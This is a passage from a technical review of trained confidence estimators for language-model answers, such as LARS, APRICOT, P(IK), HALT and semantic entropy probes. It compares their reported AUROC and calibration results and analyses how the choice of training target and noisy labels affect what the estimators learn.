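On NaturalQA the scores were lower, ranging from 0.772 to 0.812, but LARS again came first for every source model. It scored each answer without extra sampling, using one pass through a network far smaller than the source model. Combining LARS with semantic entropy, which does require sampling, made little difference, changing the AUROC on TriviaQA by between −0.006 and +0.020.

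The comparison favours LARS because it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers to similar questions, while the formulas and most of the sampling methods use no labels. The fairest comparison in the paper is with SAPLMA, a probe trained on the source model's hidden states with the same labelled data. SAPLMA reached only 0.741 for Llama 2 7B and 0.736 for Llama 3 8B, which suggests that LARS makes better use of the labels, although later results from the same research group weaken that conclusion.

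The test also includes only the most probable answer to each question, so the AUROC measures how well LARS ranks answers to different questions. Zenn and Geiping found that log-probability is fairly good at this but nearly useless for choosing among answers to the same question. LARS might be better at choosing because it trains on several answers per question, but this test doesn't measure that.

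### What the words and the probabilities contribute

To find out which inputs matter, Yaldiz and colleagues trained reduced versions for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA:

| Input | Network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and token probabilities | RoBERTa | 0.851 |
| Answer and token probabilities | RoBERTa | 0.832 |
| Question and answer | RoBERTa | 0.750 |
| Token probabilities | Small feed-forward network | 0.721 |
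| Fixed-length summary of the text, plus token probabilities | Small feed-forward network | 0.666 |

The text-only version matches the best fixed formula even though it has no information about how the source model produced the answer. It has presumably learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong and what wrong answers usually look like, and RoBERTa may also encode a few of the facts itself. A good part of LARS's performance therefore doesn't depend on token probabilities.

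Adding the probabilities raises the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.851, so they contain information that the text lacks. The improvement may come simply from combining two separate pieces of evidence, in which case averaging the outputs of the two reduced models would give much of the same improvement. Or the network may need the words to interpret the probabilities, for example to discount the high probabilities that Llama 2 7B gives to dates. The paper doesn't report the averaging test, which would help distinguish these explanations.

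The last row of the table is some evidence for the second explanation. That network received both the text and the probabilities, but the text came as one summary vector, so the network could not match a probability to its word. It did worse than the network that received only probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest another reason, that the summary added many inputs but little useful information, which made the network generalise less well. The probabilities-only version also used a simpler network than the text-only version, so 0.721 may underestimate what the probabilities alone can do.

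It is hard to tell what LARS has learned by inspecting the trained model. Unlike a fixed formula, it doesn't give each token an explicit weight, and Yaldiz and colleagues list this as a limitation. If it gives a correct answer a low score, the user can't easily find out whether a word, a probability or the topic of the question was responsible.

### How much labelled data it needs

With only 1,000 labelled questions, LARS beat the best fixed formula on TriviaQA, and it kept improving with more. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, did worse than the smaller RoBERTa-base, though Yaldiz and colleagues didn't carefully tune the larger model's training settings.

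LARS can also be trained without reference answers, by asking a language model whether each of Llama 3 8B's answers is correct and using its verdicts as labels. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, LARS reached an AUROC of 0.837 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.746 for the judge's own verdicts. When Llama 3 8B judged its own answers, LARS reached 0.809 and the verdicts 0.635. Both LARS scores are below the 0.872 it reached with reference answers but above the best formula's 0.799.

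LARS can be more accurate than the verdicts it was trained on. One reason is that random errors in the verdicts partly cancel out over thousands of examples. LARS also receives the token probabilities, which it can use to separate answers that the judge wrongly grouped together. Neither advantage would help with mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

### New questions and new source models

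LARS performs worse on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on. When Yaldiz and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.851 after training on TriviaQA but 0.778 after training on NaturalQA, although both datasets consist of short factual questions. The best formula scored 0.751, so training on NaturalQA removed almost three quarters of LARS's lead. For Llama 3 8B, it removed about two thirds.

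They also trained LARS on TriviaQA and NaturalQA together and tested it on WebQA, another set of factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Source model | WebQA: best formula | WebQA: LARS | GSM8K: best formula | GSM8K: LARS | GSM8K: LARS trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.603 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.656 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.836 |
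| Mistral 7B | 0.640 | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.657 | 0.726 | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.706 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.615 | 0.676 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.738 |

LARS still beat the formulas for every source model on WebQA, but it had almost no advantage on GSM8K. Yaldiz and colleagues write that it won on GSM8K for every source model except Llama 3 8B, but their main table also shows it very slightly behind for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. They point out that TriviaQA's answers are mostly names, while GSM8K's are numbers. Training on GSM8K itself raised the AUROC by 0.078 to 0.152, so the method works on mathematics but needs labelled mathematics answers.

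Changing the source model hurt performance less. Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on one model's answers and tested it on another's, for all 20 pairings of the five models. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.002 to 0.057 lower than that of a LARS trained on the tested model's own answers, but higher than the best formula's in every pairing. For instance, a LARS trained on Llama 2 7B scored 0.836 on Llama 3 8B's answers, compared with 0.874 for one trained on Llama 3 8B.

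This is convenient for anyone who often replaces a source model, and it fits the text-only result. The training questions came from the same datasets each time, and a question about an obscure battle is likely to be hard for all five models. So some of what LARS learns is probably about the questions rather than any one source model.

LARS also worked in other languages once it had training data in them. Yaldiz and colleagues translated the TriviaQA questions into Turkish, German and Spanish, had Llama 3 8B answer in each language, and trained LARS on the results. It reached AUROCs of 0.831, 0.843 and 0.852, compared with 0.747, 0.779 and 0.761 for the best formula.

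### Later tests of LARS

The same group published two larger comparisons in 2025, which added the commercial model GPT-4o mini. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with more than 30 methods for predicting whether an answer is true. LARS again did well on short answers, with an AUROC of 0.861 on TriviaQA for Llama 3 8B and 0.852 for GPT-4o mini. On GSM8K it scored 0.834 and 0.840 for the same two models.

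However, the hidden-state probe SAPLMA scored 0.850 on TriviaQA for Llama 3 8B, only 0.011 less than LARS. In the original paper, the gap for this source model and dataset was 0.136. The difference in test samples is unlikely to explain an improvement of more than 0.1 in the probe's score, so that paper's version of the probe was probably weak. Where hidden states are available, a probe may do about as well as LARS, but LARS also works with commercial models that return log-probabilities without hidden states.

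LARS was also much less accurate on long answers. The library splits biographies into individual claims and scores each one. LARS reached an AUROC of 0.677 for Llama 3 8B and 0.640 for GPT-4o mini. Asking the source model for its confidence did better, at 0.698 and 0.717.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether a cut-off for withholding answers still works on new questions, which AUROC doesn't measure. They used labelled questions to choose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, applied those cut-offs to TriviaQA, and measured the gap between the target share and the share actually caught, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%.

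| Method | Llama 3 8B: cut-off set on TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: set on GSM8K | GPT-4o mini: set on TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.289 |

LARS was about as reliable as the formulas when the cut-off came from other TriviaQA questions. With a cut-off from GSM8K, it missed its target for GPT-4o mini by 29 percentage points on average, the largest error of the 16 methods tested on that model. A user who sets the cut-off on one kind of question and applies it to another could therefore let through far more errors than intended.

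Bakman and colleagues also prompted the source model to answer confidently and without hesitation. This made many methods less accurate, and on GPT-4o mini the methods based on token probabilities lost the most accuracy. Earlier chat messages and typing errors in the question did little harm.

There is less evidence from other groups. *HARMONY* (2025) uses LARS as a baseline for models that answer questions about images and reports significantly better results from combining token-level uncertainty with hidden states. This is plausible because the hidden-state probe did well in the later comparison, but researchers who propose a new method have little incentive to make an old one perform as well as it can. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) applies LARS to systems that look up material before they answer. The detailed results for LARS all come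 from its designers, and their source models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger and often reason before they answer, so the AUROC values may not hold for them.

### Estimators that use the alternatives as well

LARS receives the probability of each written token but not of the tokens the source model might have written instead. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* that this leaves out how the remaining probability is distributed. If a token had a probability of 0.5, the other 0.5 might belong to a single other token or be spread over dozens of tokens with 0.01 each. These are different kinds of uncertainty, but LARS would get the same vector for both.

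LOS-Net, a confidence estimator, is a transformer with about a million parameters. For each position in the answer, it receives the source model's highest next-token probabilities (usually the top 1,000) in descending order, along with the probability and rank of the token the model wrote. It doesn't receive the words themselves. In six tests with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 0.015 to 0.059 higher than that of a transformer that received only the written token's probability and rank. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, LOS-Net scored 0.726 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.667 for the other transformer.

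In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) designed an estimator that needs no more alternative tokens than commercial services return. At each token it takes 20 log-probabilities and five numbers computed from them, such as the entropy of the alternatives. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions. It then averages its internal vectors over the 15% of tokens where they are largest, so that a short run of uncertain tokens isn't averaged out in a long answer.

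HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses from four kinds of task, including summaries and question answering, and tested on ten. It scored 0.670 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Random guessing scored 0.507. HALT's score fell to 0.593 when it used only the written token's log-probability instead of all 20 log-probabilities.

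A text-only classifier that Shapiro and colleagues trained on the same responses scored 0.619. The probabilities did better than the text here, whereas the text did slightly better in the LARS experiments. This difference makes sense because HALT receives 20 probabilities per token and has a network suited to sequences. Most of its test tasks were also missing from the training data, so patterns in the wording were less likely to carry over. Neither HALT nor LOS-Net combines the probabilities of alternative tokens with the text, which would be the obvious next step from LARS.

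The HALT results have an important limitation. The test responses came from many sources, and Shapiro and colleagues obtained the log-probabilities by running the finished texts through Llama 3.1 8B. HALT therefore uses token probabilities from a model that didn't write the text, as Quevedo and colleagues did with their outside evaluator. On answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself, the AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on the conversational questions in CoQA and 0.59 on news summaries.

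These numerical estimators also transfer poorly between source models. HALT's score fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when Shapiro and colleagues applied the version trained on Llama 3.1 8B to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that LOS-Net, applied unchanged to a new source model or dataset, detected errors no better than simple probability scores. After less than a minute of further training on the new source model, it beat those scores in 15 of 18 cases. LARS probably transfers better because words mean the same thing whichever model wrote them, while the typical range of probabilities differs between models.

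It is less clear how much these estimators gain from the order of the tokens. The best classifier that Shapiro and colleagues trained on summary statistics scored 0.430, far below HALT, and they attribute the gap to how uncertainty changes over the answer. But summary statistics also discard detail about individual tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) separates the two effects on a related task, raising an alarm soon after a hallucination begins. Most of the improvement over a simple linear detector came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence along the sequence.

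### Long reasoning answers

RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and LARS uses two positions for every answer token, so it can read about 250 answer tokens at most, and fewer once the question is included. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Newer text encoders accept longer inputs, but length isn't the only difficulty.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that confidence based on token log-probabilities becomes less well calibrated as the reasoning goes on, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The paper instead proposes measuring how uncertain the model is about the final answer after each step. Answers were more likely to be right if this uncertainty fell at every step. Keeping only those answers, about 74% of the total, raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Selecting by the uncertainty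 at the last step raised it by 2.2 points, and the total fall in uncertainty had almost no correlation with correctness. The method uses about 1,500 tokens per question, so it takes more compute than using token probabilities alone.

Falling uncertainty is a good sign only if the model is converging on the right answer. Uncertainty would also fall if the model settled step by step on a wrong answer, such as "Sydney". *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states this condition explicitly and tests it in sixteen models by checking whether the probability of the true answer rises as the entropy falls.

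Token probabilities in the final answer may still be useful, even though the reasoning has usually determined that answer already. *Know What You Know* (2026) reports that in small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, uncertainty in the answer part of the output separated right from wrong better than uncertainty in the reasoning part. One possible reason is that reasoning contains many choices of wording that lower the token probabilities without affecting the result.

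Trained estimators for reasoning are so far simpler than LARS. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a small set of features to summarise how uncertainty changes during the reasoning, and trains a logistic regression and a set of decision trees on them to predict whether the final answer is correct. It repeats this using only the beginning of the reasoning, since an early warning could save the computation needed to finish a failed attempt. Like most versions of LARS, these classifiers are trained separately for each combination of source model and dataset.

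## What the estimator is trained to predict

LARS is trained to predict the correctness label of each answer. Other estimators are trained to predict the share of several sampled answers that are correct, or the source model's accuracy on similar questions. These targets can differ widely for the same question. The choice of target determines what the confidence means, regardless of which network produces it.

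### One question, three targets

Suppose a source model can begin its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" in four ways: "Sydney" with probability 0.30, "Canberra" with 0.25, "The" with 0.25 and "It" with 0.20. (The numbers are invented.) The answers that begin with "The" or "It" go on to name Canberra. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces "Sydney", while sampling tokens according to their probabilities produces an answer that names Canberra 70% of the time.

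Suppose someone wants a training target for this question. They mark the model's greedy answer, then ten sampled answers, and finally its greedy answers to 20 questions about capital cities.

| Target | Result | Value | Answers needed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the greedy answer | wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Share of correct samples | 7 of 10 right | 0.70 | 10 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | 11 of 20 right | 0.55 | 1 |

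The confidence used to decide whether to show a user the wrong answer "Sydney" should be near 0, and only the label trains the estimator to predict that. An estimator that receives the question and "Sydney" but trains on the sampled share, 0.70, learns to give a wrong answer fairly high confidence. The sampled share is more useful for deciding whether to ask this model the question at all, since it estimates the model's success rate on that question.

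The sampled share is uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so another ten samples could easily give 0.6 or 0.8. Using 30 samples reduces the standard error to about 0.08 but takes three times as much computation.

Measuring accuracy on similar questions takes little compute because the model answers each question only once. But the model may be better or worse at this question than at the others in the group. Here the target is 0.55 and the true success rate is 0.70, and adding more questions about capitals wouldn't remove the difference.

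If the estimator receives only the question, training on the correctness label gives the same result on average as training on the share of sampled answers that are correct, provided the labelled answers are random samples. The results differ if the labels come from greedy answers, as with this model, whose greedy answer is always wrong although most of its samples are right.

### What training converges to

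Take all the cases in which the estimator receives the same input x, and let η be the share of them with a correctness label of 1. If the estimator outputs f for this input, its average cross-entropy loss over these cases is

L(f) = −η log f − (1 − η) log(1 − f)

The slope of this function is

L′(f) = −η/f + (1 − η)/(1 − f)

The slope is zero at f = η, negative below it and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the estimator outputs η. For example, if 70% of the answers that share an input are correct, an output of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for an output of 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. So although every label is 0 or 1, training pushes the estimator's output towards the probability that an answer is correct given the estimator's inputs.

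This ideal result requires unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Real inputs almost never repeat exactly, so the network has to infer η from similar inputs. A large network trained on few examples can instead memorise the individual labels, which pushes its confidences towards 0 and 1. The result also holds only for the mix of questions in the training data, because the same input may have a different share of correct answers in another mix.

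When the target is a teacher's number T, estimators often train on the squared error (f − T)². Let m be the average of T over all the cases with input x. The average loss is then

(f − m)² + Var(T)

where Var(T) is the variance of the teacher's numbers over those cases. The student can't change the variance, so the best it can do is output m, the teacher's average confidence given the student's inputs.

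The teacher's estimate for a question can be written as T = c + b + e, where c is the true probability of correctness, b is a systematic error and e is a random error that averages to zero. The average of T is then the average of c plus the average of b. A student trained on many ten-sample shares can therefore be closer to the true success rate than the teacher's estimate for a single question, but more training data does not remove the systematic error.

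Smoothing can also remove real differences. If the student can't distinguish two questions with true success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, it will output 0.7 for both.

The choice of target matters more than the choice of loss, because squared error and cross-entropy are minimized by the same prediction for a given kind of target. That prediction is η for correctness labels and the average target for fractional targets.

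### How answers get their labels

All three targets in the table depend on marking answers right or wrong. Training an estimator on thousands of answers requires an automatic way to mark them.

The strictest grading method is exact match, which compares the answer with a reference string. It works when answers are short and have a fixed form, but it would mark "The capital of Australia is Canberra" wrong if the reference is "Canberra". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used string comparison for the trivia questions in TriviaQA. They put ten example questions and answers before each one so that the source model would almost always use the expected format. For programming tasks, they could run tests on the code instead.

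Overlap measures allow some variation in wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come in between. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer to get precision (P) and by the length of the reference to get recall (R), then combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). The sentence about Canberra has six words, one of which matches the one-word reference, so P is 1/6, R is 1 and the score is 0.29.

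In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, a threshold they took from earlier work, or if it contained the reference word for word. The sentence about Canberra passes only the second test. Both tests can accept wrong answers. "Not Canberra but Sydney" contains the reference. If the reference is "George H. W. Bush", the answer "George W. Bush" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.86, although it names his son.

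A language model used as a judge can handle these cases because it can take meaning into account. Yaldiz and colleagues labelled the training data for LARS this way. But a judge needs more compute than a string comparison, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

Wrong labels change what the estimator converges to. Suppose the labelling method marks a share r of right answers as wrong and a share w of wrong answers as right. The estimator then learns

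(1 − r)η + w(1 − η)

instead of η. If r and w are both 0.04 for every kind of answer, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.868 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.132. That is a mild distortion, and it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It is worse if the errors depend on the wording. With exact match, r might be 0 for one-word answers and close to 1 for full sentences, and the estimator would learn to distrust full sentences. The same errors also affect the reported scores if the test labels come from the same method.

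### P(IK): learning from the share of correct samples

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". It is the probability that an answer sampled from the model to a question will be correct, so the estimator receives only the question.

Kadavath and colleagues worked with Anthropic's own models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which had been pretrained on text but not yet trained as assistants. To build the estimator, they took a copy of the source model, added an output layer that produces one logit at the last token of the question, and trained the whole copy together with the new layer. They also considered training the model to state its confidence in words, as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, but saw no major gains from this in early experiments.

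For each question, the source model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 30 times, with 20 labels of "I know" and 10 of "I don't know". The average cross-entropy over these copies equals that of a single example with a target of 2/3, so the procedure trains the model to predict the sampled share of correct answers without a special loss. The labels for a single question contradict each other, and Kadavath and colleagues found that the model needed unusually large batches (7,680 examples) to learn from them.

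One version of the estimator was trained on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing word in a passage. Both were tested on these tasks and on the math problems in GSM8K, which neither had trained on. The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the 0-or-1 outcome, so lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

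| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

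The confidences were also very well calibrated on TriviaQA. The version trained on TriviaQA still ranked questions from other tasks better than chance, and arithmetic problems very well, but its confidences on these tasks were often far from the actual success rates, and mostly too low. On LAMBADA they were low for nearly every question, which is why the Brier score is worse than that of a constant 0.5. Training on LAMBADA itself fixed this. On GSM8K, training on four tasks improved the ranking but made the confidences too high instead of too low. Larger models generally ranked unfamiliar questions better than smaller ones.

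These AUROC values aren't comparable with those for LARS, because they measure how well the estimator ranks questions, not answers. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of its 30 samples were correct. A question with 14 correct samples was therefore counted as unknown and one with 16 as known, though the difference may be due to chance. The cut-off also affects the Brier score. If a question had a success rate of 0.7, an estimator that predicted 0.7 would get a Brier score of 0.09 on it instead of 0, even though it was trained to predict the success rate.

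P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Its P(IK) training had included no such articles. For GSM8K problems, a correct hint raised P(IK) more than a misleading one, and a hint from a different problem lowered it. So P(IK) tracks whether the model can answer using the information in the prompt as well as its stored knowledge.

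A P(IK) trained this way might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. In the TriviaQA test set, they found 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, as one would expect if P(IK) reflects the particular model, but the differences were small. An estimator that captured precisely what each model knew would have separated the two groups much more clearly.

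They also swapped the training data. A copy of B predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for a copy of A. Both copies reached 0.863 when predicting A's success. Access to the source model's own weights therefore helped in predicting B's success but not A's.

A high success rate doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer, either. The paper credits Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers in that range at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

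Measuring agreement between sampled answers instead of their correctness can understate how often a model is right. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues derive confidence from how consistent the sampled answers are, which requires no labels. But Kadavath and colleagues found that on programming problems, the entropy of the sampled answers became less informative as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different correct solutions. The share of correct samples would still be high in that case.

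### APRICOT: learning from accuracy on similar questions

APRICOT, the method of Ulmer and colleagues, needs only one answer from the source model for each training question. The target for a question is the model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. Mbacke and colleagues also use the model's results on similar questions, but they give them to their classifier as an input. APRICOT uses them only to set the training target, so the finished estimator needs just the text of the question and the answer.

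To form the groups, a sentence-embedding model first turns every question into a vector. The HDBSCAN algorithm then makes each dense region of vectors a cluster. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave out questions that don't fit any cluster. Ulmer and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to three. If the source model correctly answers two questions in a cluster of three, all three get a target of 0.67.

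The estimator is DeBERTaV3, a pretrained text encoder similar to the RoBERTa model used in LARS. It takes the question and answer as input and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the cluster accuracy. For comparison, Ulmer and colleagues trained a second version to predict whether each answer is correct, using cross-entropy loss.

Some clusters contain closely related questions, such as three about the number of fluid ounces in a quarter, a half and a whole imperial pint. Others contain loosely related ones, such as a cluster that combines the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* with IBM's Deep Blue and a handheld device from Apple. A model's success on one of those questions is weak evidence that it can answer the others. In CoQA, where each question refers to a passage, one cluster consists of variations on "Did she have any children?", whose difficulty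 presumably depends on the passage.

Ulmer's thesis reports an average similarity of 0.60 between questions in the same TriviaQA cluster, compared with 0.00 for random pairs. This is weak evidence for the method because the questions were clustered by their embeddings, and the similarity is computed from question embeddings too. It also doesn't show that the questions in a cluster are about equally hard.

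Most clusters were small, and many had the minimum of three questions, so many of Vicuna's targets were 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. An accuracy measured on three questions has a standard error of up to 0.29, twice that of the ten-sample share in the Canberra example. The estimator has to average out this noise over many clusters.

The cluster accuracy includes the question's own label, which makes up a third of the target in a cluster of three. If the source model got the other two questions right, the target is 1 when its answer to this question is right and 0.67 when it is wrong. In small clusters, the target therefore still contains some information about the particular answer, so the answer's text can help the estimator predict the target.

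Ulmer and colleagues trained on about 12,000 questions per dataset and tested on 1,500. The source models were GPT-3.5 and Vicuna v1.5 7B, an open model derived from Llama 2. Each cell of the table gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Source model and dataset | Length-normalised score | Trained on labels | Trained on cluster accuracy | Cluster accuracy, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.79 / 0.05 | 0.81 / 0.16 | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.07 |
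| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.69 / 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.06 | 0.71 / 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.03 |

APRICOT had the highest AUROC, or tied for the highest, in every row. These results were far better than those Mbacke and colleagues later got from it with default settings. Using the cluster target instead of the label target made little difference to the ranking, except for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. The cluster target's main advantage was better calibration, with an ECE 0.07 to 0.12 lower.

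This is surprising, since cross-entropy on labels should converge to the probability of correctness and the cluster target shouldn't. One reason may be that 12,000 hard labels aren't enough to get close to the ideal. Another is that Ulmer and colleagues gave extra weight to whichever label was rarer. If the source model's overall accuracy is π, this balancing moves the lowest point of the loss from η to

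(η/π) / (η/π + (1 − η)/(1 − π))

GPT-3.5 was right on 85% of the TriviaQA questions. For an answer with an 85% chance of being right, the weighted loss is therefore lowest at an output of 0.5. The weights should distort the confidences far more in this test than in the other three, but the label-trained version's ECE was about the same in all four, so the weights can't be the whole explanation. Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of target. Ulmer and colleagues also didn't rescale the label-trained version's outputs after training, and rescaling might have removed much of its calibration error.

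In each of the four tests, at least one other method had a lower ECE than APRICOT. On TriviaQA, the plain length-normalised score had a lower ECE for both source models. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, asking the model for its confidence as a percentage gave an ECE of 0.01, against APRICOT's 0.06, but an AUROC of only 0.63. On CoQA, when GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering, the length-normalised score had an ECE of 0.01 but an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

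The lowest ECE values for Vicuna are harder to believe. When asked to rate its confidence on CoQA on a scale from "very low" to "very high", it had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45. A well-calibrated method can't have a Brier score much above 0.25, so either the two numbers cover different sets of answers or one of them is wrong. Vicuna also often failed to give a rating in the requested form. On TriviaQA, it gave one for only 19% of the questions.

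Ulmer and colleagues also tried giving the estimator more text. Adding GPT-3.5's stated confidence on TriviaQA lowered the ECE from 0.06 to 0.03 without changing the AUROC. Their detailed results show little sign of the further gains they report from letting the source model reason step by step before it answered. With the reasoning included and no stated confidence, the AUROC fell in three of the four tests and stayed the same in the fourth. The AUROC for Vicuna on CoQA fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

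Given only the question, the estimator reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 (last column of the table), so much of what APRICOT learns is which questions the source model tends to get wrong. Adding the answer raised the AUROC by about 0.1 in three of the tests, but by only 0.01 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, perhaps because a stronger model's wrong answers to trivia questions look much like its right ones.

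## Training a small network to reproduce the spread of sampled answers

Unlike the targets in the previous section, the spread of the source model's sampled answers can be measured without marking answers right or wrong. If a model gives many different answers to a question that has only one right answer, most of them must be wrong, so a wide spread is a sign of likely error even when nobody knows the right answer. Several research groups have used distillation to train models that predict the spread, or a confidence derived from it, without sampling at the time of use.

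### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of spread is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) breaks the calculation into sampling answers, grouping them and computing the entropy.

They sample ten answers at temperature 1, the setting at which the program draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. Suppose the question about Australia's capital gives these ten (the counts are invented):

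| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 |
| It's Canberra | 2 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2 |
| Sydney | 2 |
| Melbourne | 1 |

The answers are then grouped by meaning with a second model, a natural language inference model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Two answers count as the same only if each follows from the other. "It's Canberra, founded in 1913" implies "It's Canberra", but "It's Canberra" doesn't imply the date, so the two count as different. The program takes the answers one at a time and adds each to an existing group or starts a new one. Here it produces groups of seven, two and one.

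The semantic entropy is the entropy of the group shares:

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Without the grouping, the five different strings in the table would have an entropy of 1.56, and almost half of that would come from wording. Kossen and colleagues use this discrete version, which only counts answers and so works on models that return no token probabilities. Another version weights the groups by the probabilities of their answers.

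Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as producing an ordinary answer, because the source model has to generate five to ten answers. Grouping the answers takes further computation. Checking every pair of ten answers in both directions requires 90 runs of the inference model, although the one-at-a-time procedure usually needs fewer.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes a Bayesian estimation method that performs as well as Farquhar and colleagues' method with 53% as many samples, and that draws more samples for harder questions. It still has to sample several answers for every query.

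### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict semantic entropy from the source model's hidden states. For each training question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and stored a hidden state from that run. They then sampled ten answers from the same model and computed their semantic entropy, which the probe was trained to predict.

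Kossen and colleagues train the probe to predict whether the entropy is high or low, rather than its exact value. To make the values within each group as similar as possible, they choose the cut-off that minimises the sum of squared distances from each value to its group's average. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0. A cut-off between 0.8 and 1.6 gives a sum of 0.41, and one between 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.79, so the first three questions are labelled "low" and the other two "high".

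They divided entropy into high and low because they wanted a binary classifier to predict whether answers were right or wrong, and because binary targets made it easier to compare the probe with probes trained on correctness labels. The cut-off discards information, since a question with entropy 0 gets the same label as one with 0.8. The probe outputs a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the entropy is high. Using it as a probability of error would require separate calibration with labelled answers.

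The experiments covered hidden states from every layer and from two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. The probes could predict semantic entropy even from the question's last token, before the source model had written anything. A program could therefore look up more information or decline to answer without first generating an answer. Even when a probe uses the answer's last token, its target, semantic entropy, describes the question rather than that particular answer.

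Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 families, using four question sets, including TriviaQA and the biomedical BioASQ. On datasets they weren't trained on, the probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness labels. They didn't perform as well as the sampling methods, which need about ten times as much computation.

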